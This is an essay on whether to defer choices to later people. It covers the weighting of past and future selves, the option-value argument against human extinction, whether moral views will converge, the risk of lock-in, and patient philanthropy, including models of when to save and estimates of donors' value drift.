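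Pettigrew bases the weights on the connections between selves. One self may have benefited from another's sacrifices, or the two may share memories and beliefs or have similar values. Because similar values matter, the young man need not defer to his older self just because the older man cares intensely enough. Suppose the weight on the older man's values, w, is 0.2, so that the marsh is worth 0.6 and giving the money away is worth 0.8. If the older man cared ten times as much about his children, the marsh would be worth 6. Pettigrew answers that the weight on the older man's values should fall as they move further from the young man's. If it fell to 0.02, the marsh would be worth 0.6 again.

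This prevents the most extreme successor from getting his way, but it also gives successors less weight the more they disagree. The combined standard was supposed to be an alternative to the investor's present values, but when the disagreement is very large, the two are nearly the same.

The weights are even harder to set for separate people. An investor shares no memories with people born three centuries from now, and perhaps few values, so on Pettigrew's grounds their weight would be close to zero and the result would be close to her own verdict. If she instead gives everyone equal weight, and 99 successors agree with the older Russian, then draining the marsh is worth 2.97 and giving the money away is worth 0.01, which is close to the successors' verdict. Pettigrew's theory concerns a single life and was not meant to decide between these weightings. But his point about sacrifice suggests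 that the fellowship's graduates, who have benefited from the donor's sacrifice, may have a reason to give her values some weight when they spend her money.

Even with agreed weights, the investor needs to measure everyone's values on the same scale. A person's preferences, including those between gambles, determine her utilities only once a zero and a unit are chosen, as with temperature. Pettigrew compares averaging two selves' utilities without a common scale to averaging Celsius readings from the northern hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the southern. Multiplying all the older Russian's utilities by ten would leave his preferences the same but change the average.

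One proposed remedy is to give everyone's worst outcome a value of 0 and everyone's best a value of 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture is assigned 0, which raises the values of other outcomes, so Michael seems to value a lemon ice cream more with each torture he imagines. The economist John Harsanyi suggested instead that one person imagine being each of the others and rank their situations. This requires more empathy than, according to Paul, people can have even with the selves they will be after an experience such as becoming a parent.

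Pettigrew himself proposes comparing differences in value. Aneri might judge that joining the police has changed how much she values one complete way of life by as much as the difference she used to see between two others. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the zero and the unit. An investor would need both, because a common unit isn't enough when her choice can affect which people exist and what they value.

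The middle-aged Russian could make these judgements because he remembers what it was like to be a socialist. The fellowship's graduates cannot remember being the donor, and she will not live to become one of them, so nobody has held both sets of values. Someone could still estimate how the two compare, but nobody could check the estimate from memory.

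## Will later people be willing and able to choose better than we can?

Whichever standard an investor adopts, she has to predict whether her successors will meet it. The best-known application of deferral depends on this prediction. It is the argument that humanity should survive even if we doubt that its future will be good, because later people will know more than we do and can decide whether to carry on. Nobody could reverse our extinction.

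### The option to stop later

MacAskill argued in 2014 that even people who think human extinction would be good have a strong reason to prevent it for now, since the stakes are enormous, extinction is irreversible, and people will probably understand morality better in a few centuries. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, quotes MacAskill's remark that if humanity survives, we "always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct", or more realistically of reducing our numbers.

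Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 70% chance that humanity's long-term future would be bad, with a value of −1,000, and a 30% chance that it would be good, with a value of 1,000. Letting humanity continue for ever has an expected value of −400, so she prefers extinction, which has a value of 0. But suppose three centuries of research would reveal whether the future will be good or bad, and that those centuries account for only 1 of the 1,000 units. If it will be bad, humanity chooses extinction then, after losing 1 unit. The expected value of survival is now 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 1 = 299.3, so the pessimist should want to prevent extinction today.

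Even if the research had only a 1% chance of giving an answer, survival would still be worth about 2.6, provided humanity stopped whenever the research failed. But the pessimist's case for survival depends on humanity being likely enough to stop. If people who learned that the future was bad would stop only with probability r, survival would be worth about 700r − 400 with fully successful research, which is positive only when r is above 57%.

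Bostrom argues, in Rozendal's breakdown, that people unsure of their ultimate aims gain great option value by preserving humanity's ability to find out what is valuable, and that preventing extinction preserves that ability.

Rozendal denies that such uncertainty is enough to give survival great option value. An asset has option value when its owner may need it later, cannot replace it, and will be able to choose what to do with it once she knows more. Human civilisation roughly meets the first two conditions, although another intelligent species might evolve while the Earth remains habitable. It meets the third only if later people are able and willing to change humanity's course when the future looks bad.

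Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), focus on the choice of whether to colonise space, because most of the people who might ever live would live in futures where humanity spreads beyond the Earth. To choose better than we could, later people would need better values, a better idea of what space colonisation would be like, or a greater willingness to act on moral reasons. To refrain from colonising space altogether, they would need enough of all three, and they would probably have to resist strong economic incentives.

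They would also have to coordinate, because one group leaving would undo a collective decision to stay. If a hundred independent groups could each launch a settlement, and each had a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that they all held back would be 37%.

### Why the option may be worth little

Successors good enough to give up colonising space for moral reasons would probably have colonised it fairly well anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not give it up. They illustrate the problem with invented numbers for the value of colonising space.

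| What the investor would value after ideal reflection | Indifferent successors | Good successors |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly preventing harm | −100 | −10 |
| Creating good things as well | −5 | 100 |

They give each row and each column a 50% chance. If the two questions are independent, the average is −3.75. Good successors who discovered that preventing harm matters most would stay on Earth, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option is worth 2.5 units, but survival is still slightly worse than extinction. If indifferent successors also stopped whenever they were doing harm, the average would be 25. So the option provides less than a tenth of the benefit it would provide if everyone used it.

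By comparison, raising the chance of good successors from 50% to 60% would add 10.25 units, about four times the option's value. The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* questions whether a society would be a dystopia if its inhabitants could reflect carefully and agree to end it. The post similarly recommends devoting some effort to improving the future that survivors will have, while stating that it does not recommend a higher risk of extinction.

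The post quotes an earlier essay by Lukas Gloor, who thought that even some well-informed people greatly overrated the argument. He reasoned that if modest, philosophically careful altruists control the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. He was more worried that events would accidentally pass a point of no return before such people gained control. Rozendal agrees that the option is worth little and adds that it could be misused, since a small group with the power to end humanity might do so when the future looked wonderful.

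Another reason to expect less from survivors is that a world in need of rescue from extinction is more likely than other worlds to be badly coordinated or poorly directed, as MacAskill (2025) observes in *Better Futures*. Suppose our world is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful world has a 1% risk of extinction and a future worth 100, while a careless one has a 19% risk and a future worth 10. The average surviving world is worth about 60. But 95% of the extinctions that a donor could prevent would happen in careless worlds, so the average world she saves is worth only 14.5.

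### Replies on behalf of survival

Well-meaning people can do terrible things out of ignorance, and they would stop if they knew better. The table assumes that good successors who have missed the importance of preventing harm cause only 10 units of harm. If they instead caused 100, perhaps by spreading insects to thousands of planets before discovering that insects suffer, the option to stop would be worth 25 units instead of 2.5. Gloor accepts that some risk of this kind would remain even after long reflection, and that later discoveries could change which risks matter most.

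The value of leaving choices to later people therefore depends largely on why the investor is unsure about the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think survival has a lot of option value if she trusts her successors but doubts her own moral views. They think deferring the decision about space has no option value if she is confident in her views but doubts that her successors will be altruistic.

One commenter on the forum post doubts that even reflective successors would choose well. Many people hold values that the commenter finds horrifying, and careful humans might accept enormous risks of suffering for the sake of great happiness, or endorse harsh retribution. The commenter imagines machines that reflect at length on whether to fill the universe with green or blue paperclips, which would not reassure anyone who wanted something other than paperclips.

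Another reply is that the future may be good without anyone having to correct it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that, because so many preferences about the world are possible, successors are far more likely to be indifferent to what the investor would want after ideal reflection than to want exactly the opposite. If the investor wants some class of beings to be free, her successors may well not care about those beings, but they are unlikely to specifically want them to be unfree.

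In the earlier formula for mixed successors, this is an argument that o is small. It does not establish whether s, the effect of indifferent people, is positive or negative, and people who merely want cheap meat already cause enormous suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that agents who set out to create happiness could do so far more efficiently than indifferent agents cause suffering by accident, so a little benevolence might outweigh the harm from widespread indifference. This is plausible if powerful people spend resources on creating happiness, but it is hard to test. MacAskill also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. Since he gives bad things roughly four to ten times as much weight, he still needs them to be considerably rarer.

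If humanity died out, another species might evolve on Earth and colonise space, or extraterrestrials might settle the places humans would have. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such civilisations would probably share fewer of our reflected values than our descendants would. Even someone who expects human colonisation to be bad should therefore expect colonisation by others to be worse, and object less to human survival.

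The universe might also already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer what they call a wild guess at how this could look to someone who cares only about preventing harm. They assume that successors spend 40 times as many resources on aims like ours as on opposed aims. They put a 20% chance on the universe already containing beings we would care about, and suppose that successors would then use a quarter of their altruistic resources to reduce existing harm. On these assumptions, about 2.5% of all resources would create harm and about 5% (0.2 × 0.25 × 97.5%) would reduce it. They call this two-to-one ratio an upper bound, since there might be too little existing suffering to absorb so much help.

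Neither Brauner and Grosse-Holz nor Rozendal opposes efforts to prevent extinction. They point out that these efforts often also prevent smaller catastrophes, which humanity would survive but which could make its future worse. A donor who funds protection against pandemics can value this effect without assuming that later people will decide wisely whether humanity should continue.

### Would reflection bring people together?

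Good successors will be more common if people who think carefully tend to reach the same conclusions. *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research group Forethought, asks whether most people with power would eventually agree on an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence".

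Wanting to do what is best is different from wanting things that happen to be good. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks that is best would change her plans if she learned that another cause mattered more, while someone devoted to helping the poor may carry on as before. Convergence requires people to want to do what is best, because otherwise they would stay attached to whatever they valued at the start.

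The essay sets a high standard for success, because it assumes that a near miss would lose most of the value humanity could achieve. An investor who would be satisfied with a peaceful and prosperous future has more reason to expect enough agreement to achieve it.

People with different values now agree on the importance of health, wealth and autonomy because these serve many different ends, but that agreement may not last. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, and someone who values satisfied preferences can agree that people should be healthy. With much better technology, though, the hedonist might design a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy, and the two would no longer want the same things. *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes a similar division that may already be emerging. Some people want the future to stay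 recognisably human in its values, while others think a great future must be radically different from humanity today. Both groups want to avoid an obvious catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, but they may disagree profoundly about what should happen next.

People also have practical reasons to profess the views of those around them. The essay gives the example of the Mormon Church, which had endorsed polygamy. Under heavy pressure from the United States government, its president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Hardly anyone has reflected for long, either. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles, and people who agree now may similarly diverge as they reflect further.

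Past moral change gives optimists a better argument. Over a few centuries, opinion in much of the world has turned against slavery and in favour of democracy and equality for women. Even most undemocratic governments now claim to be democratic. In surveys, people tend to shift towards secular values and self-expression as their societies industrialise and then move beyond industry. If education and wider knowledge produced these changes, more of both might produce further progress.

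MacAskill's argument in 2014 relied on moral progress continuing, but he and Moorhouse now consider the evidence for this weak. People brought up with modern values will see a trend towards those values as an improvement. The trend might also have depended on who industrialised first, who won the Second World War, or economic conditions that will not last. Many of its successes came about because oppressed people campaigned for themselves, which chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do.

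Whether there has been moral progress overall also depends on the standard. To a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, the fall in family size may be an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, there would now be over a billion Americans enjoying life in a rich democracy. Farmers also slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. These examples do not refute moral progress, but they make it harder to project a single upward trend into the future.

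The other optimistic argument is that people have been bad at moral philosophy. Bostrom suggests that human brains may be as poorly suited to it as dogs are to walking on their hind legs. Much better reasoners, perhaps including machines, could correct errors of fact and logic, and this might resolve a good deal of disagreement. *Dialogue* is a published debate about whether goodness is a natural category that any good learner would discover. One participant thinks that recent language models have grasped this category and are no longer merely imitating human values, and takes this as evidence for an older belief that a mind better than ours at every kind of thinking would also be better at morality.

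Even if that is right, people need not take the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare future advisers to those of today's politicians, who hire people to help them achieve their aims and seldom to question those aims. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that after endless reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy the present. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may also fail to convince them today, just as a Sumerian priest might not see the point of online privacy.

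Wealth might make people more generous, since each additional possession benefits them less. According to the essay, rich successors would probably spend a larger share on others, but altruism probably would not dominate. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they donate about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some desires may also have no limit, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

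The essay's main argument against convergence does not depend on such habits. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them do not want to act on them. If there are none, people with different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same views. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. This is a strong objection to relying on near-perfect agreement, but a weaker one to expecting reflection to remove some cruelties that depend on factual mistakes.

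In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise this estimate to nearly 10%, but he lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer study.

Such estimates affect what an investor should fund. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of what is possible, removing all the risk adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of the best feasible future's value. Raising the future to its full potential, with the risk unchanged, adds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. MacAskill admits that nobody knows how easy such improvements are to make, and regards this as the strongest argument against giving them priority.

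### Bargaining without agreement

If most successors never share the investor's values, the minority who do may still gain a great deal through trade, as the owners of the laboratories and theatres did. *Convergence and Compromise* describes this as the most likely route to a very good future, even if the minority is only one person in a million.

Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and a utilitarian minority owns 10 of them. If the majority wants a comfortable society in the Milky Way and has little use for the rest, it will sell its other galaxies cheaply, and both groups can have almost everything they want. But if members of the majority want as many shrines to themselves as possible, they lose something with every galaxy they give up, and the minority may end up with only its original 10.

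Trade is also possible when the same resources can serve two aims at once. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Groups with similar views may have less to offer each other than groups with different views. For example, two religions that care mainly about worship, but worship different gods, may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with environmentalists.

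An investor with an unlimited desire for good outcomes therefore needs to know how many others have unlimited desires of any kind. The essay's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand had the right altruistic preferences, such people might make up one in a hundred of those who always want more resources. They would then be a larger share of those competing for distant galaxies than of the whole population, but still a small one.

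Threats could undo the benefits of bargaining. If successors use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and each of those units does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good, the harm outweighs the good from the other 99%. The right institutions are therefore essential, and majority rule may not be enough. A majority could ban something it slightly dislikes even though a minority values it more than anything else.

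If nobody else is likely to share her values, an investor might consider seeking power for herself instead of helping successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone with a billionth of the world's power. They suppose that if values don't converge at all, the future would achieve a hundred-millionth of what it would if she had all the power. Increasing her power a hundredfold would raise that to about a millionth. If values do tend to converge, MacAskill and Moorhouse think she could do more good than that by slightly improving humanity's chance of survival or the quality of its future. They therefore recommend acting mainly as though convergence is possible, because more is at stake if it is. Their conclusion assumes that she cannot multiply her power enormously, which is true of most donors but less obviously of a head of state.

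### How lock-in could remove the ability to choose

Later people's good intentions will not help if they inherit a future they cannot change. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines lock-in as civilisation entering, or being drawn towards, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The paper judges lock-in at least as likely as extinction this century, though it does not base this on a numerical model.

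Artificial general intelligence could make lock-in possible by enforcing a constitution indefinitely. Human officials die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but a digital enforcer could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed. A dictator might seize power without this technology, use his first ten years in power to secure another twenty, and then acquire machines that could keep his regime in place permanently.

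Settling space could also produce lock-in. Stars are so far apart that a group holding one star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The first division of territory could then last for ever, along with the values of each group. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the forum post quotes, adds that settlers who leave before humanity has reflected together may be too far apart to coordinate afterwards, even if they all become wiser.

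Some people believe that the effects of everything short of extinction will eventually fade. Dictatorships have fallen and empires have broken up, and Greaves and Tarsney saw no clear mechanism that would make better values persist as reliably as extinction does. Forethought proposes exact copying and easily defended territory as such mechanisms. These give a reason to doubt that only extinction lasts, but they are predictions about technologies that nobody has yet used in this way.

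Bostrom mentions the possibility that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time, in which case the details of an early settlement might matter little. Forethought replies with the example of an immortal dictator who learns what is good but does not care, or who avoids learning it because he does not want his aims to change. The example shows that convergence is not inevitable, but leaves open how often a decent civilisation would fail to improve.

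An effort to save humanity can cause lock-in. Forethought imagines that small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. In this example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% by making it more authoritarian and less diverse.

To compare the two effects, let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 marks what happens without the new policy, and 1 marks what happens with it. The policy changes expected value by

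(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

Without the government, P is 0.99 and K is 1. With it, P is 1 and K is 0.95. The change is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04, so in this example humanity does better to accept the risk. If the risk were 10%, the government would be worth having.

Forethought suggests ways to postpone permanent decisions, such as treaties that expire unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming territory in space. But a commenter on the forum post points out that even an undesirable lock-in may be worth keeping if it prevents something worse. Few investors would regret a permanent ban on torture, even though it would limit later people's options.

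MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society better placed to make such choices. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures remained open. But preventing any one group from ruining the future may take a strong central authority, which a dictator would also need in order to close off the alternatives.

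## Should a donor save money for later donors?

Money is the easiest form of capacity to measure, so patient philanthropy lets an investor roughly quantify the case for investing in successors. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, describes an early example in *Investing to give* (2020). In 1784 a French mathematician wrote a parody in which Benjamin Franklin wanted money to grow for centuries and then pay for utopian projects. Franklin was amused, and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for 200 years. In 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million.

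### Why impatience benefits a patient donor

Investments pay a return partly because most people would rather have things sooner than later. Someone who wants a car now will pay interest to avoid waiting ten years for it. A donor who thinks relieving a given pain matters as much in a century as it does today doesn't mind waiting, so she can collect that interest. In its introduction to an interview with the economist Philip Trammell, 80,000 Hours calculates that $1,000 growing at 5% a year becomes about $17 million in 200 years.

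Saved money can grow, but each dollar may do less good later because people may be richer by then. Greaves and Tarsney point out that saving can still do more good if the fund grows faster than the good done by each dollar declines. They also report Trammell's argument that if most of a cause's funders are impatient, they will spend too much early by a patient donor's standards and leave the cause short of money later, so an extra dollar saved does more good than an extra dollar spent now.

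### Waiting while others spend

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models two funders of the same public good, such as research on a disease. Each has a fixed budget and can see what the other has spent. They value the research equally but discount the future at different rates. Each extra dollar spent in the same year does less good than the one before.

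A funder acting alone would spend a constant share of her remaining money each year. If r is the return on her investments, ρ the rate at which she discounts later welfare, and γ a measure of how quickly extra spending in one year loses its value, that share is

α = (rγ − r + ρ)/γ.

Suppose r is 5% and γ is 2. An impatient funder with a ρ of 5% would spend 5% of her fund a year, and a perfectly patient one would spend 2.5%.

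The difference becomes much larger when they fund the same thing. Under Trammell's equations, if each starts with $100 million, the impatient funder spends $8.75 million a year until her money runs out after 17 years. The patient funder spends nothing during that time, and his fund grows to $233 million. He then starts giving away $5.8 million a year, which he raises by 2.5% annually for ever.

The more patient donor waits because the less patient donor is already spending more in the early years than he thinks right, so his money does more good later. She has no reason to save, since he will fund the later years. If they had to choose their plans at the same time, she would spend $7.5 million a year for 22 years. Because she can choose first, she spends faster, and he takes over sooner.

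A smaller patient funder should wait even longer. If he had $10 million and the impatient funder had $100 million, he would give nothing for 53 years. Trammell proves that in this equilibrium the two funders never spend at the same time, however slightly their patience differs. But Trammell also finds equilibria that leave both better off, in which each funder keeps to an agreed schedule because the other would punish a departure from it. A patient funder might therefore do better to negotiate with the impatient one than just to wait.

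American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell uses the model to show that when a patient funder controls only a small share of a cause's money, such a rule can reduce the good he does almost as much as confiscating his whole fund would. Most of the good he could do lies in the distant years after the other money has gone, and the rule makes him spend before then.

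In 2021, two US senators proposed payout requirements for donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor sets money aside for charity and chooses the recipients later. These accounts held almost $150 billion. Critics accuse the account owners of withholding money from charity. Trammell replies that patient donors surrounded by impatient ones would rationally delay their giving in this way.

That doesn't tell us how many of the owners are patient in his sense. Fortune (2025) describes a report on the Giving Pledge, whose billionaire signatories promise to give away most of their wealth. The report found that most of them were getting richer faster than they were giving, but outsiders can't tell whether a donor is waiting for the right moment or will never get round to giving. Even effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, are not all perfectly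 patient. Trammell cites a survey in which 44% of 377 respondents did not discount later welfare at all, while 10% discounted it by 5% a year or more.

Nobody's values change in Trammell's model. The patient funder assumes that in 17 or 53 years his fund will still exist, and that whoever controls it will still want to pay for the research.

### What a saved dollar is worth

To drop that assumption, let δ be the share of the fund's expected value that disappears each year because its managers' values drift or somebody seizes the money. Let g be the annual decline in the quality of the opportunities available. Compared with 1 unit spent now, a unit saved for T years is then worth

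e^((r − δ − g)T).

The earlier funding model applies here, with a growth factor of e^(rT) and a probability e^(−δT) that successors share the donor's aims. Saving is better whenever r is greater than δ + g, and a longer wait magnifies the gain or loss. If r is 5%, g is zero and T is 50 years, the saved unit is worth about 4.5 when δ is 2% and about 0.6 when δ is 6%. The model treats all other successors as indifferent, so it overstates the value of saving if some of them would do harm.

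Saving can have a high average payoff even when most funds fail. Suppose many donors each invest $1,000 for 200 years at 5%, and 2% of the surviving funds fail every year. More than 98% of the funds will have failed by the end, but the survivors will hold about $17 million each, so the average is still about $300,000 per donor. A donor who maximises expected value should be happy with this average, though she should expect her own fund to achieve nothing.

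The formula becomes less believable over very long periods because r cannot stay constant. At a continuous 5%, $1 million would grow to about $72 quadrillion in 500 years, far more than all the wealth in the world today. Trammell cites earlier economic models in which patient people come to own a growing share of wealth and interest rates fall as they lend it out. A few patient donors can therefore take the market return as given, but a whole society of patient savers would lower it.

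### How often do donors lose interest?

The best-known estimates of δ come from effective altruists, who have counted how many of their friends and colleagues drifted away. Savoie (2018), in *Why It’s Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, looked at people he had met during his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. Of the 16 who had been giving around half their income or making a comparable commitment, 9 were still doing so. Of the 22 whose commitment was closer to a tenth of their income, 8 had kept it. He did not count switching to another cause as drift.

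If everyone who cut back counts as a total loss, these figures imply a δ of about 12% a year for the first group and 20% for the second. But asked about the first group, Savoie estimated that roughly three-quarters of those who drifted had only moved from the higher level to the lower one. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, infers that only about 2 of the 16 dropped out completely, which implies a δ of about 2.7%. With a return of 5%, these people should therefore have saved if only complete dropouts count as losses, but not if everyone who cut back does.

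Savoie calls his data a convenience sample, since he included only people he knew well enough to follow. He suspects this understates drift, because he tended to befriend the more dedicated members and lose touch with those who left.

Todd reviewed this sample and five others. Of 69 people who attended a weekend retreat in 2014, about 10 had dropped out six years later, but only 1 of the 24 listed as speakers had. Of 17 people who worked or volunteered for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011, he thought 3 had dropped out after nine years and another 2 had become less involved. A comparison of two surveys of the movement suggested a much higher dropout rate, with 40% of those who took part in 2014 gone by 2018, but this method also counts people who stayed involved and merely stopped filling in surveys as dropouts.

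Todd's overall estimates depend heavily on how involved people were initially. The table converts them into annual rates and shows what a unit saved for 50 years would be worth if each rate stayed constant, the return were 5%, and everyone who became less involved counted as a total loss.

| Group | Less involved after five years | Equivalent δ | Value of a saved unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged, with close ties to the movement | 10% | 2.1% | 4.2 |
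| The 2,000 or so most engaged | 20% | 4.5% | 1.3 |
| Enthusiasts without close ties | 30% | 7.1% | 0.3 |
| People who pledge donations but are otherwise little involved | 40% | 10.2% | 0.07 |

Todd himself calls these estimates rough guesses. He and his colleagues classified many of the people from memory. Most members of the movement were under 35, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when members have children or approach retirement. Todd also assumed that the movement would survive and noted that it had not yet been through a major scandal. All of these samples predate the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was among the movement's largest donors.

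Later work added some evidence but did not remove these doubts. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021) found that 50–70% of the people who took part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's projects in 2020 had taken part again by some point in 2021. The lower end may partly reflect people who changed their email addresses, since the count mostly relied on those addresses to identify people. Among conference attendees who worked for effective altruist organisations, 95.3% were still active by at least one measure, but their salaries depend on the movement, so they may not be a good guide to whether donors will stay loyal to it.

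*Retention in EA—Part III* compares the movement with older ones, including Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. It calculates a drop-out rate of 42% every five years from the 11% of Freedom Summer volunteers who were very involved in the antinuclear movement twenty years later. That rate is far higher than Todd's figure for committed people, but volunteers who didn't join the antinuclear movement had not necessarily abandoned their values.

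The reasons people give for drifting suggest that some drift is preventable. Jurczyk (2019), in *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, interviewed 18 members. Most reported no significant drift, and those who did often blamed burnout, competing values or a loss of connection with the community. But none of the counts separates people who lost interest from people who learned something. Todd deliberately did not judge whether anyone had left for good reasons, so a member who left the movement after correctly concluding that her favourite charity was useless could raise δ.

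The risk of money being diverted from a donor's aims also depends on whether a person or a fund holds it. Savoie recommends that donors who are unsure where to give put the money into a donor-advised fund, so that they cannot later spend it on themselves. Founders Pledge considers value drift and loss of ownership meaningful risks, but thinks a well-designed fund could mostly avoid them, for example by being under a legal duty to give to charity. This duty would protect the money from the donor's future self better than from future trustees, who could still give it to a charity the donor would not have chosen, such as an opera house. Some foundations have departed from their founders' aims despite having good lawyers.

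### Why a single rate of loss can mislead

Drift probably slows with time, because the least committed people leave first. Todd gives an illustrative schedule for the most engaged members, in which 10% leave in the first five years, 7% of the remainder leave in the next five, and 15% of the rest leave over the following twenty. On this schedule about 71% stay for thirty years, compared with 53% if 10% of the remaining members left every five years. After adjusting for drift, a unit saved for thirty years at 5% is worth 3.2 units on the first assumption and 2.4 on the second.

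Uncertainty about δ has a similar effect. Suppose a donor thinks her fund is equally likely to have a δ of 2% or 6%. The expected value of a unit saved for fifty years is then (4.5 + 0.6)/2, or about 2.5, whereas using the average rate of 4% would give only 1.6. Over longer periods, nearly all of the expected value comes from the case where δ is 2%. The donor should therefore think more about whether a very durable fund is possible than about how quickly a typical one decays.

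Saving can look better than it is if a donor estimates a fund's chance of survival and the value of its money separately, because a war or dictatorship may destroy the fund just when its money would be most useful. Suppose calm and crisis are equally likely. In calm times the fund has a 90% chance of surviving, and each surviving dollar does 1 unit of good. In a crisis the fund has only a 10% chance of surviving, but each surviving dollar does 5 units. Multiplying the average chance of survival, 50%, by the average value of a dollar, 3, gives 1.5. The true expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.7, less than half as much.

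Donors' losses may also be correlated. If their movement has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the most engaged group's δ rises from 2.1% to 4.1%, and the value of a unit saved for fifty years falls from 4.2 to 1.6. A fund's success can itself attract expropriation. Trammell quotes a 1961 warning that trusts which invested for too long would "shatter the nation's financial structure".

### Will there be better things to fund?

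So far g has been zero, but Founders Pledge thinks it matters more than δ. Its researchers compared giving $1 million now with investing it for ten years, for an imaginary donor who wants the greatest long-term impact. They multiplied estimates of the financial return, the chance that the money would still go to high-impact projects, and the change in how much good the best projects do. They estimated that investing had a 70% chance of doing more good and an expected impact nine times that of giving now, with a 90% credible interval from 0.1 to nearly 40 times.

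Most of the ninefold gain comes from the forecasts of experts who expected other people's research to uncover much better projects within a decade. A ninefold gain over ten years corresponds to r − δ − g of about 22% a year in the formula. If r is 5% and δ is 2%, opportunities must be improving by 19% a year. That might happen for ten years in a young field, but fifty years at that rate would make a saved dollar worth 59,000 times as much as one spent today. The estimate is best read as a reason to wait while researchers are learning quickly.

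Founders Pledge itself says that a donor might stop investing when the learning slows. For helping people alive today, which economists have studied for much longer, it estimates that investing would do only 2.1 times as much good as giving now in expectation, with a 50% chance of doing better. It also warns that its experts disagreed and its survey had important limitations. The best projects might become scarcer as more donors compete to fund them.

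A donor who saves while waiting for better information also depends on others to do the research. If every donor waited, much of that information would never be produced. Founders Pledge treats "investment-like" giving separately. This giving increases the money or people available for later projects, and Founders Pledge thinks it might do as well as investing in shares. The fellowship that trains doctors and economists is an example.

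Some comparisons that seem to favour giving now leave out what the savings would eventually buy. Binfarè and Zimmerschied (2021), in *Doing Good and Doing It With (Investment) Style*, quote a foundation that gave $10 billion to global health institutions. If it had invested the money in American shares for 18 years and then passed on the balance, developing countries would have received about $17 billion after inflation. The foundation compares this with the roughly $200 billion in value that it estimates its grants created, but those countries could have spent the $17 billion on health too. Waiting would have done more good if a dollar of health spending at the end achieved at least 59% of what it achieved at the start, that is, if g was below about 3% a year. g may well have been higher, since cheap vaccines and bed nets reached many of the easiest cases during those years.

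Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, asks who should do the saving. A donor with $10 billion could give it to poor people today, who could invest it in an index fund themselves if they wanted their descendants to have more. If they would rather spend it, a donor who saves on their behalf seems to be overruling them. A patient donor can answer that she gives equal weight to people born a century from now, whom today's recipients have no duty to represent. No estimate of r or δ will resolve this disagreement about whom the money is for.

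Greaves and Tarsney accept that future needs may be less acute and that a fund may be seized or misused, but they think these risks lower the best amount to save without bringing it to zero. Because so little charitable money is now invested over very long periods, they find it very plausible that more long-term saving would be an improvement, even if later donors spend it on the needs of their own day. This conclusion covers only small increases from the current level, and they do not settle whether long-term funds should hold 1% of charitable money or half.

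### Is the decisive period near?

MacAskill expects later people to know more. He also argues, in his working paper on the hinge of history, that very few of all the people who will ever live can live at the most influential time, so anyone who believes they do needs unusually strong evidence.

However, a saver also needs her money to last until the influential time, and with a δ of 2%, a fund has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 500 years. She has a reason to spend now if the present is more influential than any time her fund is likely to reach, by more than the fund would grow, even if the present isn't the most influential time in history.

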